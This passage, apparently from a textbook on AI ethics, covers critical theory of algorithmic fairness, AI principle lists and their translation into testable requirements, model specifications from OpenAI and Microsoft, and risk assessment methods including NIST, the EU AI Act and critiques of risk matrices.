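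- **Framing.** Engineers leave out part of the system that determines whether the outcome is fair. A developer may guarantee that racial disparities will stay below a limit if courts follow the score. Judges follow it only some of the time, so the guarantee may not hold for the decisions that put people in jail.
- **Portability.** Engineers reuse a tool where its assumptions fail. The anthropologist Madeleine Akrich studied light bulbs and generators that worked in France but failed in West Africa. Their designers had not considered how villagers would share a generator or pay for electricity.
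- **Formalism.** Engineers mistake a mathematical definition for the full meaning of fairness. In American law, firing a woman because of her race is illegal, while firing her for another reason may be legal. A formula that looks only at outcomes cannot tell the two cases apart.
- **Ripple effects.** Engineers overlook how a tool changes the people around it. If judges see a score for dangerousness at sentencing, they may give less weight to rehabilitation, which has no score. Defendants may also lie when a questionnaire asks how many of their friends have been arrested.
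- **Solutionism.** Engineers assume that the best solution involves technology. A court that wants to jail fewer people before trial could release those accused of non-violent crimes by default, and might then need no score.

Selbst and colleagues suggest considering the traps in reverse order, so that a team first asks whether to build anything. They accept that nobody can model a whole society, but they recommend including at least one social element, such as the judge's response, in any analysis of fairness. The recommendation is realistic, but a team could still choose whichever element is easiest to model.

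Critical theorists rely on research of this kind, but they also judge the practices it describes. An ethnographer who sits with recruiters for a month might report that they never open the fifty-first application. A manager could accept that finding and be pleased, while a critical theorist would judge that the practice subjects applicants to unjustified power and would want to end it.

### Race as a column in a dataset

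Fairness tests usually depend on a column that records each person's race. Hanna, Denton and colleagues (2019), in *Towards a Critical Race Methodology in Algorithmic Fairness*, object to treating race as a fixed attribute, like blood group. They regard it as a *social construct*, meaning that history and politics produced the categories and could have produced different ones. The categories still affect people's lives. In the United States, census interviewers used to decide which race to record. From 1960 people identified their own, so a person's recorded race could change between two censuses even if nothing else about them did.

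The problem affects even the field's most famous dispute, which concerns COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica reported racial disparities in its scores, and the program's maker defended it by reanalysing the same data. Both sides relied on racial labels from the sheriff's office in Broward County, Florida. One of the journalists told Hanna and colleagues that he did not know how the county had assigned the labels. The race listed in a police record may come from the person's own answer, an earlier document or an officer's impression.

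Hanna and colleagues adapt a scheme from sociology that separates several things researchers measure under the name of race:

| Dimension | Typical measurement | Suitable for studying |
|---|---|---|
| Racial identity | Open question about oneself | Voting, attitudes, social networks |
| Self-classification | Boxes on a form | Population change, rates of illness |
| Observed race | Another person's judgement | Discrimination, criminal justice |
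| Reflected race | "What race do most people think you are?" | Perceived discrimination |
| Phenotype | Skin colour, hair, facial features | Discrimination, segregation |

A bias audit can give different results depending on whether it uses the race applicants report or the race recruiters perceive. An employer's equal-opportunities forms record how applicants classify themselves, but a recruiter may react to a surname or an accent. If an applicant ticks "white" and recruiters assume she belongs to another group, an auditor who uses the form will count any discrimination against her in the wrong group.

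Hanna and colleagues advise researchers to explain who assigned the categories and why, and to collect more than one measure where they can. They also recommend studying racism directly. Their example is a review by Rashida Richardson and colleagues of 13 American jurisdictions with predictive policing, software that forecasts crime. In nine of them, the software took in data from periods when the police were under investigation for corrupt, racially biased or otherwise illegal practices, a problem that can be seen without comparing the forecasts by race.

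Deleting the column would not help, for the same reason that deleting home addresses would not. The researchers Sebastian Benthall and Bruce Haynes proposed replacing race with categories that software infers from patterns of segregation. Hanna and colleagues reject the idea, partly because people would interpret the new categories as race anyway.

### Colonial patterns and hidden labour

Decolonial theorists use *coloniality* to mean patterns of colonial power that have outlasted colonial rule. *Decolonial AI* (Mohamed, Png and Isaac, 2020) identifies uses of AI that fit these patterns. Suppose the ranking program's provider paid workers in a poor country to label job applications, tested early versions on job seekers there, and sold the finished product in a rich country. People in the poor country would supply the labour and bear the risk, while people in the rich country would collect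 the profit.

Mohamed, Png and Isaac propose three tactics. The first is for engineers to examine their field's assumptions as part of their technical work. The second is for those who usually teach to learn from those they usually teach, as the provider's developers might learn from the people who label its data. The third, which is the hardest to put in a project plan, is to renew "affective and political communities", meaning ties of feeling and common purpose.

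Data feminism, an approach to data work based on feminist theory, gives similar advice. Its seven principles, reproduced in *I Am Human, Just Like You* (2024), include examining power, considering context and making labour visible. *Reimagining Data Work* (2026) describes workshops whose organisers applied these principles to data annotation (labelling the examples a system learns from) and acknowledged the intellectual and emotional work it takes.

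Other recent researchers have returned to the Frankfurt School. Herbert Marcuse, one of its first generation, argued that modern technology carries an ideology of efficiency that reduces complex human situations to standard outputs. *Co-Designing Collaborative Generative AI Tools for Freelancers* (2026) uses his critique in the design process. *Synthetic media and computational capitalism* (2025) is more pessimistic, arguing that ideology becomes harder to expose once algorithms help produce and interpret culture, because critics can no longer easily separate appearances from underlying reality.

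### What a team does differently

A team that took this work seriously would start, before anyone had written a specification, by asking who wanted the ranking program and what they stood to gain. The employer saves recruiters' time and the provider earns a fee, while most applicants gain at best a quicker rejection. The team would then ask who had defined the problem. The head of recruitment may think the problem is too many applications. Applicants may think it is an employer that never replies, and current staff may think it is shifts so unpleasant that colleagues keep leaving. These problems have different remedies, and a ranking program is a natural remedy only for the first.

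Next, the team would find out who the past hires were, how they got their jobs, whether they knew that a program would learn from their records, and who labelled the data and how much they were paid. The provider's subcontractors will have some of this information, so an employer has the best chance of getting it before signing a contract.

The team would also consider not building or buying the system. Stating the shift times in the advertisement might reduce both applications and staff turnover. The employer could also draw fifty names at random from the applicants who meet the basic requirements. A lottery would ignore useful evidence of ability, but it would not favour people who resemble past staff. Selbst and colleagues also advise comparing a proposed system with existing human procedures. Rejecting the program would not automatically be fairer, because tired recruiters skimming a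 thousand applications have prejudices too.

Existing tools give little help at this stage. *A Critical Analysis of Trustworthy AI Tools* (Papademas, Ziouvelou and colleagues, 2026) examined an OECD catalogue that listed 938 tools in July 2025, including 24 trust marks, which certify AI systems as trustworthy. The trust marks mostly covered testing and operation, with much less on planning and design.

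### Standards and decisions

Critical theorists condemn domination, so they need to explain what makes it wrong. Habermas thought that Horkheimer and Adorno had left themselves unable to do so, because if reason has become a tool of domination, their own reasoning is suspect too. He looked for a standard in ordinary conversation and held that people who argue in earnest already assume the better argument should win. He derived from this assumption the principle that a norm is valid only if everyone it affects could agree to it in a rational discussion. Critics can then point out how real discussions fall short of this ideal.

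Amy Allen and other critics reply that power also shapes what people think of saying, so even a polite and open discussion may be distorted. Honneth starts instead from people's experiences of being denied recognition, which drive them to struggle for it. His approach can identify grievances that nobody has yet put into an argument, but some grievances are unjustified. For example, a man who used to get jobs through his father's friends may feel slighted by a fair hiring procedure.

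Rainer Forst, a later member of the school, proposes a *right to justification*: everyone may demand reasons for the arrangements they live under, and those reasons must hold for all sides. This is probably the easiest standard to apply to an AI system. The employer could tell an applicant that she lacks a licence the job requires, because it would have to accept the same reason in her place, but telling her that the program gave her a low score would not meet the standard.

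Theorists influenced by Michel Foucault think the search for foundations is a mistake, because power has shaped the norms philosophers would use for them. Their histories can show that a familiar category, such as the "unreliable worker", was once new and served someone's interests. But an employer could accept the history and still ask why anything should change, and the critic would need a moral standard to answer.

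Critics who talk of ideology can also be accused of paternalism, since they claim to understand people's interests better than those people do. Many recent theorists respond by treating the people they write about as equal partners in working out what is wrong. For the ranking program, that would mean discussing the diagnosis with applicants, who might reject it.

Practitioners have a more practical objection: critical theorists diagnose problems and leave others to decide what to do. Waelen concedes that critical theory is not a complete account of right and wrong. Some of its defenders see emancipation as removing the obstacles that keep people from deciding for themselves, so a theorist who made those decisions for them would defeat the purpose. That answer is reasonable for a society, but less so for a team that has to launch a system by a set date. The team can at least use critical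 theory to rule out some options, such as any ranking criterion that the employer would refuse to explain to rejected applicants. Whether recruiters should read fifty applications or eighty depends on how much time they have, how often the program makes mistakes and how serious it would be to miss a good candidate, and critical theorists have no special expertise in those matters.

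## Ethical principles and their translation into requirements

Most organisations that want an ethical standard for their AI systems adopt a list of principles. A list is quick to read, and people who disagree about Kant or Habermas can usually agree that a system should be fair and transparent. But the provider and the employer in the ranking example could sign the same list and still disagree about whether a rejected applicant should get an explanation.

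### What the lists contain

Jobin, Ienca and Vayena (2019) used a scoping review, which maps the publications on a subject without grading them, to find out how far the lists agreed. They found 84 documents with principles or guidelines for AI, 88% of them published after 2016. Companies had written 19 and government agencies 18. The reviewers labelled the ideas in each document and grouped related labels into eleven principles.

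| Principle | Documents (of 84) | Some of what the writers meant by it |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | 73 | Explaining decisions, disclosing the use of data |
| Justice and fairness | 68 | Preventing bias, a right to challenge decisions |
| Non-maleficence (avoiding harm) | 60 | Safety, security, protection from discrimination |
| Responsibility | 60 | Legal liability, acting with integrity |
| Privacy | 47 | Data protection, data security |
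| Beneficence (doing good) | 41 | Well-being, peace, prosperity |
| Freedom and autonomy | 34 | Consent, freedom from manipulation |
| Trust | 28 | Reliable technology, customers' confidence |
| Sustainability | 14 | Energy use, biodiversity |
| Dignity | 13 | Human rights, limits on automated classification |
| Solidarity | 6 | A social safety net, sharing the gains from AI |

No principle appeared in every document, but the top five each appeared in more than half. Even so, writers often interpreted the same principle differently. Those who called for transparency variously wanted developers to disclose source code, the evidence for using AI, its limitations or the money invested in it. Technical solutions came mostly from companies, and calls for audits mostly from data protection offices and non-profit groups. Few writers defined responsibility, and they disagreed about whether developers,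 designers, institutions or the whole industry should bear it. Some of the advice also conflicted. For example, developers were advised to gather larger and more varied datasets to reduce bias, but also to give people more control over their data.

The review is now mainly a record of the first wave of AI ethics and who took part in it. Twenty of its documents came from the United States and 14 from the United Kingdom, but none came from an individual African or South American country. Agreement did extend beyond the West. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence published 15 principles three days after the OECD announced its own in May 2019, and Morley and colleagues found the two sets remarkably similar. They still called the consensus "fragile", because writers may mean different things by the same word and no law stopped a country or company from switching to a more convenient list.

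### Four principles from medicine and a fifth

In 2019, Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls compared six prominent lists of ethical principles for AI, which contained 47 principles in total. Most fitted under the four principles that Tom Beauchamp and James Childress had proposed for medical ethics in 1979: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. Floridi and Cowls grouped the rest under a fifth principle, *explicability*, which covers both understanding how an AI system works and knowing who is responsible for the way it works.

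Morley and colleagues describe explicability as a second-order principle, one that matters largely because it helps people satisfy the other four. For example, an employer that cannot find out why its program ranks people as it does will struggle to tell whether the program is fair or harmful.

### Specification and balancing

In medical ethics, people apply principles in two ways. *Specification*, which the philosopher Henry Richardson described in 1990, means narrowing a principle by adding who must do what, when, how and for what purpose, until it fits the case. "Respect autonomy" might become "Get a patient's consent before surgery, unless she is unconscious and waiting would endanger her life." *Balancing* means weighing principles that still conflict after specification. Beauchamp and Childress allow someone to override a principle only if, among other conditions, they have a realistic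 prospect of achieving the aim, have no morally better alternative, and infringe the principle as little as possible.

Suppose a rejected applicant asks who ranked above her and why. A full answer would serve transparency but compromise the other applicants' privacy. The employer can resolve most such conflicts by specification, with a rule that it explains each applicant's own result and says nothing about anyone else's. But if only two people applied for a post, telling one that she was rejected because she lacks a forklift licence reveals that the other has one. The employer then has to balance the two principles, and it might decide that disclosing the licence does so little harm that it should tell her the reason.

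Both procedures require judgment. Mittelstadt (2019) points out in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* that nobody can deduce a detailed requirement from a principle without considering the technology, the setting and local norms. Every step involves a new moral decision that needs its own justification, and there is no generally accepted ranking of principles. So the fact that 73 documents endorse transparency lends very little support to any particular rule about rejection emails.

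### Transparency in four steps

For the ranking program, a team could get from the principle to a test like this:

1. The team decides who needs to know what, and why. An inspector may need the source code, but a rejected applicant mostly needs to know what counted against her, so that she can correct a mistake or improve her next application.
2. It writes a norm: every rejected applicant can find out that a program ranked her application, what lowered her score most, and how to ask a person to look again.
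3. It turns the norm into requirements with someone responsible for each. The provider makes the program record the three factors that most lowered each score. The employer sends them to the applicant in plain words within ten working days, with the address of a recruiter who can reopen the case.
4. It sets a test that the system can fail. A tester draws 200 rejected applications at random and checks that at least 196 explanations went out on time. She then reruns each application, changing one factor at a time, to see whether some factor missing from the explanation mattered more than those in it. Finally, twenty applicants read their explanations and tell her what they think went wrong.

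The rerun in the last step closes a loophole that Morley and colleagues describe. Some explanations take the form "if your income had been higher, you would have got the mortgage". Many such statements can be true of one decision, so a lender that turned someone down because of her gender could choose one that doesn't mention gender. An employer could hide its use of home addresses in the same way.

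Choosing the figures in the test is also a moral decision. By accepting 196 out of 200, the team accepts that about one applicant in fifty may hear nothing in time. The team has also chosen to serve the individual applicant. Someone who wanted transparency so that the public could debate automated hiring would have written four different steps. Writing the steps down lets this person see where the team's choices differ from her own.

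### Matching tools to principles

Morley and colleagues surveyed the help available to developers for this work at each stage of a project. They drew a grid with the five principles as rows and seven stages as columns, from the business case through design, data collection, building, testing and deployment to monitoring. To fill the cells, they searched academic databases and the web, checked over 1,000 results for relevance and practical use, and reviewed 425 sources.

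To make the rows usable, the researchers first translated each principle into requirements, largely following guidelines from a European Commission expert group. Explicability became traceability (documenting the data and processes behind a decision), interpretability, and the ability to explain the technical process and the human decisions around it. An employer would have to explain how the program scores applications and why its recruiters stop at the fiftieth. Some placements were debatable. When a reviewer asked why the protection of fundamental rights belonged under beneficence and not justice, the researchers conceded that the question was open.

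In the row for avoiding harm, a developer could start with seven principles of "privacy by design", follow a step-by-step privacy assessment, run code that strips out unneeded data, train the system to resist attacks, and finish with a privacy audit after launch. Few rows were so well stocked. Morley and colleagues found three gaps:

- The tools clustered around explaining a finished system during testing. Most of these were statistical, and did little to help developers give people a meaningful explanation. Tools for beneficence were nearly all meant for the planning stage.
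- Few tools helped developers assess effects on individuals, and fewer still effects on society. The column for deployment was almost empty.
- Most tools came with little guidance on how to use them, and many required a high level of skill.

The first gap probably reflects what engineers find tractable, since explaining a score looks like a mathematical problem. The grid also understates the work on fairness, because Morley and colleagues left out most of the large technical literature on it. Drawing on Habermas, they wanted the tools to prompt people with opposing views to give each other reasons. They did not want developers to tick off one tool per cell, though developers with a deadline may well prefer to do that.

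### Four supports that medicine has

Mittelstadt's main argument is that principles work in medicine because of the supports around them. He names four that AI development lacked in 2019.

Doctors share the aim of promoting the patient's health and have a *fiduciary duty*, a legal duty to put the patient's interests first. AI developers have no equivalent of the patient. The provider of the ranking program owes its duties to its shareholders and the employer that pays it, not to the applicants. Hospitals also face commercial pressure, but Mittelstadt argues that strict regulation keeps this pressure from overriding patients' interests. As of 2026, AI developers still have no general duty of loyalty to the people their systems judge.

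Medicine also has a long professional history, in which scandals led to new rules. The Nuremberg Code of 1947 followed Nazi experiments on prisoners, and the American Belmont Report of 1978 followed the Tuskegee syphilis study and other abuses. AI developers come from many fields with different customs, and often never see the people they affect. Their work has led to many scandals since 2019, but they still have no common training or licence through which to pass on the lessons.

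The third support is a set of proven methods for turning principles into practice, such as ethics committees and detailed codes that doctors have revised over decades. AI developers now have many methods, including the 226 tools that Kuehnert and colleagues collected, but there is less proof that they work. *The Third Moment of AI Ethics* (Hladikova, Wang and Martinho, 2025) concludes from earlier studies that the tools have had little effect on professional practice.

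Accountability has changed most. A negligent doctor can be sued or lose her licence, whereas in 2019 an AI developer who broke an ethics code risked, at worst, expulsion from a professional body she did not need to join. The European Union's AI Act of 2024, which applies in stages, gives providers and deployers of high-risk systems legal duties backed by fines. These duties fall on organisations, which fits Mittelstadt's view that AI ethics should address businesses as well as individual developers. His proposal to license the developers of high-risk systems has made little progress.

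The supports for medicine's ethical principles took centuries to build, and Mittelstadt admits that they have not prevented all misconduct. Their absence in other fields is therefore a reason to build them, and he himself says that principles would count as a success if they led to strong regulation.

### An experiment with a code of ethics

In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether developers behave differently when they have principles in front of them. They used the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large professional body, and recruited 63 software engineering students and 105 American professionals with at least five years' experience. Each participant imagined having just joined a company as lead developer. The researchers told a randomly chosen half that the company's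 culture rested on strong ethical standards. They told the other half that it rested on the ACM code, and showed them a short version with a link to the full text.

Everyone then responded to 11 short cases, most adapted from questions programmers had posted online. In one, the developer could copy company data onto a personal drive to work at home, or stay late at the office. Participants picked one of two actions or said they were unsure. The researchers compared the groups case by case, with a statistical correction because making 11 comparisons increases the likelihood of finding a difference by chance.

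They found no significant difference in any case, among students or professionals. Excluding students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result.

The result suggests that handing people a code is not enough, but this evidence is weaker than it may sound. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered at the company, so the experiment compared the code with a general reminder rather than with no reminder. Some cases were too easy to reveal much. In one, 27 of 29 students with the code chose to stay late, as did 32 of 34 without it. In other cases the groups were too small to distinguish a real effect from chance. In a case about collecting users' data, for example, 28% of students with the code and 44% of those without it chose the first option. The participants also only reported what they would do, and they might act differently with a manager waiting.

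One case resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that reduced a car's emissions only during official tests. Nineteen students mentioned the scandal afterwards, and none had been willing to write the cheating software. Students who did not mention it were significantly more willing. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers may learn more from notorious cases than from codes of ethics. That is plausible, but students who follow such news may also be more scrupulous to begin with.

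Research on codes of ethics in other professions is mixed. McNamara and colleagues cite several studies in which people with a code made fewer unethical choices, and others that found no effect. Mittelstadt cites a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier studies, that found no discernible difference from merely having a code, but did find an effect where organisations enforced the code and made it part of their culture.

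### Ethics washing and the OECD principles

If a code without enforcement changes little, a company gives up almost nothing by publishing one. Critics see such codes as another form of ethics washing, meant to make the company look responsible or to keep regulators away. In *The Uselessness of AI Ethics* (2023), Luke Munn calls AI principles meaningless because they are too vague to settle disputes, isolated because the industry and the universities that train its staff largely ignore ethics, and toothless because nothing happens to those who break them. Mittelstadt finds it hard to dismiss the charge that many industry initiatives are "virtue signalling" to delay regulation, and adds that such promises give politicians a reason not to legislate. The choice of 84 documents would also have made it easy to commit a related abuse that Floridi calls "ethics shopping", in which an organisation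 picks the principles that suit what it already does.

Defenders reply that principles give people a shared vocabulary and can later become law. The first claim is fairly well supported. Morley and colleagues argue that people from different fields would find it harder to design systems together without a common framework, and the four medical principles have long helped doctors and ethics committees name what they disagree about.

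The OECD principles on AI cover well-being and sustainable development, human-centred values and fairness, transparency, safety, and accountability. They are not legally binding, but part of the OECD's text has passed into law. In 2023 the OECD revised the definition of an AI system that accompanies the principles, and the European Union's AI Act and the Council of Europe's 2024 treaty on AI both use nearly the same definition.

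The link is looser for the principles themselves. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses a high-risk system in hiring must tell applicants so, and people can demand an explanation of the system's role in certain decisions that seriously affect them. These duties closely resemble the norm in the second of the four steps above. But European legislators also had guidelines from their own expert group, and they might have written much the same rules without the OECD. The defenders are therefore right that principles can prepare the ground for law. The companies may still have engaged in ethics washing, because five years passed between the OECD principles and the Act, and a company could have used its published principles throughout that time to argue that legislation was unnecessary.

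### Principles written for the model

Until recently, principles for AI were addressed to people, but developers of general-purpose models now also write principles for the model and train it to follow them. OpenAI's version is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes as a formal framework for how the company's models should behave. OpenAI published a revision on 29 October 2026 and explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models need to understand human intentions and values to judge well in situations their instructions do not cover.

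The revised Spec has five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises them:

- Faithfulness to human intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means understanding what people are trying to achieve and helping them do it.
- Harm minimisation means keeping within firm safety limits and considering the foreseeable consequences of an action.
- Honesty and transparency mean being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and where it is uncertain.
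- Human agency means leaving people better able to grasp their options and make their own decisions.
- Care means taking account of the situation of everyone affected, respecting social and professional norms, and doing reliable work.

A "chain of command" settles which instructions apply when they conflict. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. OpenAI also dropped most of its detailed style rules. It now calls the model "GPT" instead of "the assistant" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*).

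Microsoft published its own draft, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct*, for public comment in September 2026. Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft AI, called it a constitution of sorts for future models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026). Revell's *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (2026) reports that the 37-page draft is meant to guide development from 2027. The draft puts human control before capability, autonomy and task completion, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must let people shut it down and must abandon any task that it could complete only by getting round the rules.

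Both companies thus supply the order of priority among principles that Mittelstadt found missing. They impose this order themselves, and people who would have ranked the principles differently can comment but not vote. A written order also does not guarantee that models will behave accordingly. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec and that it is exploring new training methods.

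Specification also remains difficult. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version close to the old one, which he thought solid. His main criticism is that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they don't show the model or a reader what OpenAI wants in hard cases. A hard case might arise when a recruiter asks a chatbot to sort applications by how long each person is likely to stay. A model that followed the recruiter's intent would sort them as accurately as it could, using home addresses if they helped, while one that gave weight to the applicants' interests might leave the addresses out or ask the recruiter first. Testers can at least give a model the same case hundreds of times, with and without the addresses, and tally its responses.

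## Risk assessment

Once a team has turned its principles into requirements, it has to work out how a system might break them and which failures to deal with first. Teams usually do this with risk assessment, a method adopted from fields such as finance and cybersecurity. Assessors treat a risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be, and they often multiply the two.

### Six steps

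The Ada Lovelace Institute found five parts in most of the versions it surveyed: identifying risks, prioritising them, planning what to do, monitoring and communicating. Prioritising means rating each risk before ranking it, so a team assessing the ranking program would take six steps:

1. It lists possible harms, considering what happens if the program fails, if recruiters misuse it, and if it works exactly as designed. People returning from a career break might rank too low. The program might drop applications in file formats it cannot read. A hacker might steal applicants' data.
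2. It rates each harm for likelihood and severity, commonly from 1 to 5. Suppose the career-break problem gets 4 and 3, the unreadable files 3 and 3, and the theft 1 and 5.
3. It ranks the harms. Multiplying the ratings gives 12, 9 and 5.
4. It decides on a treatment for each. The provider could remove employment gaps from the score, recruiters could open unreadable files by hand, and the employer could delete old applications. If too much risk remains, the team can abandon the program.
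5. It monitors the risks after launch. Teams find it hard to say when a system has changed enough to need a new assessment, so many also set a fixed date for one.
6. It reports the results. Public bodies often publish theirs, but some companies do not even disclose that they made an assessment.

The scores contain less information than they appear to. An event scored 4 for likelihood is more likely than one scored 2, but it could be twice as likely or a hundred times as likely. Verbal ratings do not help much. Eight to Late's blog post *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* (2009) cites research by David Budescu and colleagues in which people understood the same verbal rating differently, even with guidelines on what it meant.

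### An American framework and a European law

The main American version of the procedure is the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023), which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, publishes for voluntary use. NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) divides the work into four functions. *Govern* covers policies, training and responsibilities. *Map* covers the system's setting and possible effects, and ends with a first decision on whether to go ahead. *Measure* covers testing, and *Manage* covers what the organisation does about the results.

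In the European Union the procedure is a legal duty for providers of high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 9* reproduces the relevant part of the AI Act, which describes a continuous process that lasts as long as the system does. The two texts arrange the six steps like this:

| Step | NIST framework | Article 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Identify | Map: intended uses, people affected, possible benefits and harms | Known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights |
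| Rate | Map for first estimates, Measure for tests | Estimates for normal use and for foreseeable misuse |
| Rank | Manage: by impact, likelihood and available resources | No separate step |
| Treat | Manage: mitigate, transfer, avoid or accept | Better design first, then controls, then information and training for deployers |
| Monitor | Measure and Manage: tracking, complaints, a way to switch the system off | Review of data from systems in use |
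| Report | A record of remaining risks to buyers and users, and news of incidents for those affected | Documentation of the whole process |

Article 9 is stricter about testing. A provider must test the system before selling it, against measures and probability thresholds chosen in advance. But the article covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. A provider could argue that the danger of many employers relying on the same program comes from the market and falls outside the article. Some deployers have a separate duty to assess effects on fundamental rights, which may cover some of the risks the provider leaves out.

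Neither text specifies how much risk is acceptable. NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023) leaves the limit to organisations, though it advises them to stop developing or using a system that poses unacceptable risks, for example where severe harm is already occurring. Article 9 requires the remaining risk to be judged acceptable but gives no standard for that judgement. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), a draft European standard meant to support the law, also specifies no acceptable level and would have each provider set its own objective criteria.

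NIST is revising its AI risk management framework, and in July 2025 the White House told it to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. The current Govern function includes a category on diversity in the teams that assess risk, so the revision may affect who takes part in assessments as well as the framework's wording. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the postponed rules for high-risk uses such as hiring apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. The supporting standard was still a draft in late 2026, and its German edition, DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026), was open for comment until 11 November.

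### The risk matrix and Cox's proof

Many teams rank risks with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other. Each cell has a priority, often shown as a colour. The assessor finds the cell for each harm and reads off whether the risk is low, medium or high.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, proved that a risk matrix can put risks in the wrong order. Suppose a team scores likelihood and severity from 0 to 1 and splits each scale at 0.5 to make a two-by-two matrix. Harm A is that people returning from a career break rank too low (likelihood 0.45, severity 0.45). Harm B is that rejection emails go out a day late (likelihood 0.55, severity 0.05). The matrix can rank B above A because only B falls in the upper half of either scale, yet A's likelihood multiplied by its severity is about seven times B's.

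| | Severity below 0.5 | Severity 0.5 or more |
|---|---|---|
| **Likelihood 0.5 or more** | Medium (harm B) | High |
| **Likelihood below 0.5** | Low (harm A) | Medium |

Multiplying gives a risk of about 0.20 for A and 0.03 for B. The late emails (B) carry about a seventh of A's risk, yet they get the higher priority because B is just over one of the lines and the matrix does not account for how far it is below the other.

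A risk matrix can rank a whole list of risks in the wrong order. In *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015) explain Cox's case, in which severity falls as likelihood rises. Suppose the two always add up to 0.75. In the low cell, both numbers are below 0.5, so both are also above 0.25, and their product is more than 0.125. In a medium cell, one number is 0.5 or more and the other is 0.25 or less, so their product is at most 0.125. Every "medium" risk is therefore smaller than every "low" one. A team deciding whether to treat a low or a medium risk first would be right half the time if it tossed a coin, but never if it followed the matrix.

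Organisations are often left with a mixture of frequent small harms and infrequent grave ones, because they have usually already taken steps to make their worst accidents rare.

The matrix correctly ranks any harm in the high cell above any harm in the low cell, because the first has a product of at least 0.25 and the second has a product below that. Comparisons involving the medium cells can be wrong, and a larger grid has many more of these cells. Cox calculated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. Users can add errors by colouring the cells inconsistently. JPT, a magazine for petroleum engineers, reports that most of the papers in one review of their field did this, so that some red cells stood for smaller risks than some yellow ones.

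### Is a crude ranking better than none?

Defenders of the matrix can accept all of this arithmetic. They reply that a team with forty possible harms and two weeks to work on them has to choose which to address first, and that even a rough ranking keeps it from spending those weeks on minor harms such as late emails. They also value the discussion involved. Vatanpour and colleagues think that building a matrix can get staff talking about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, provided that managers treat the result as one input to a decision.

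Vatanpour and colleagues also tested how much Cox's problem matters, using Canadian data on twelve infections that patients could catch from blood transfusions. Frequency and severity were strongly negatively correlated (−0.81), as Cox's argument requires, but the infections in the higher category still had greater calculated risks than those in the lower one. Misranking appeared only when the researchers added four invented data points based on the pattern in the real ones. Two of these were classed as medium although their calculated risks were smaller than that of a virus classed as low.

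This result is only slightly reassuring, because twelve infections are a small sample and the researchers had assigned the severity figures themselves, from 10 for the mildest diseases to 100,000 for the deadliest. The low category also contained risks that differed a thousandfold, so a manager who treated them all alike would have wasted much effort. The researchers tested how the matrix ordered the risks, not whether it helped anyone make better decisions. Cox had found little rigorous research on that question in 2008.

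*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, a 2021 review, argues for replacing ratings with measured quantities and probability distributions. This approach would suit a provider that knows how many applications its program fails to read each month. But nobody has comparable figures for a harm that has never happened, and an invented probability of 0.037 is no better than a rating of "unlikely". Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that also sells risk-management software, suggests spending less time on whether a likelihood is 3 or 4 and more on how an accident could unfold and which safeguards would stop it.

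An easier fix is to estimate likelihood and severity as numbers, multiply them, and only then assign a priority. Vatanpour and colleagues describe a scheme for drinking water in Alberta that works this way. It probably avoids rankings that are worse than random, but its results are only as good as the estimates. For the ranking program, a team could reasonably use a matrix to identify the obvious extremes, then debate the middle cells case by case.

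### An assessment by an outside contractor

Published accounts of real assessments are rare. *Algorithmic Bias and Risk Assessments*, by Hasan, Brown and colleagues, describes their four years of second-party assessments for clients of the consultancy BABL AI.

The contractors first agree with the client which algorithms and data to examine and what to publish. They then identify as wide a range of harms as they can, without yet judging how serious each one is. To find these harms, they read research and press reports on similar technology, and talk to customers, users, designers, developers and support staff. Leaving that judgement until later makes it less likely that someone will dismiss an unfamiliar harm before anyone has looked into it.

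Next the contractors group the harms by the product feature that causes them, and ask how much the product needs each feature. If a résumé-screening program works nearly as well without reading applicants' hobbies, the client can drop hobbies, which may be a stand-in for race or class. For each harm, the contractors multiply magnitude by likelihood, and they do the same for the harms of the closest alternative without AI, such as recruiters reading the applications.

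Comparing total harm is not enough. Hasan and colleagues give the example of driverless cars that hit fewer pedestrians than human drivers do, but whose victims are disproportionately people of colour. They would count that as a significant harm even though fewer pedestrians are hit overall.

The contractors also use the assessment to decide what to test for bias. With a hiring program, they might compare how often it rejects well-qualified applicants from different racial groups. They fix the scope and the test data before testing, because adding or removing a few records can change the result of a small test. Ideally one person would choose the data and another would run the test, but their team was too small for that. They use the results to update the ranking of risks.

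One of their main lessons is that users were often harmed because they misunderstood the product, which clearer communication and training could have prevented. They also warn that a client who is not committed to acting on the advice may get nothing from it. Confidentiality agreements kept them from describing actual cases, so their examples are only modelled on real work. They give no figures on whether clients changed their products or whether harm fell. The account is therefore weak evidence that the work succeeds, though it is good evidence of how a careful contractor works.

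### Whose risk, and who accepts it

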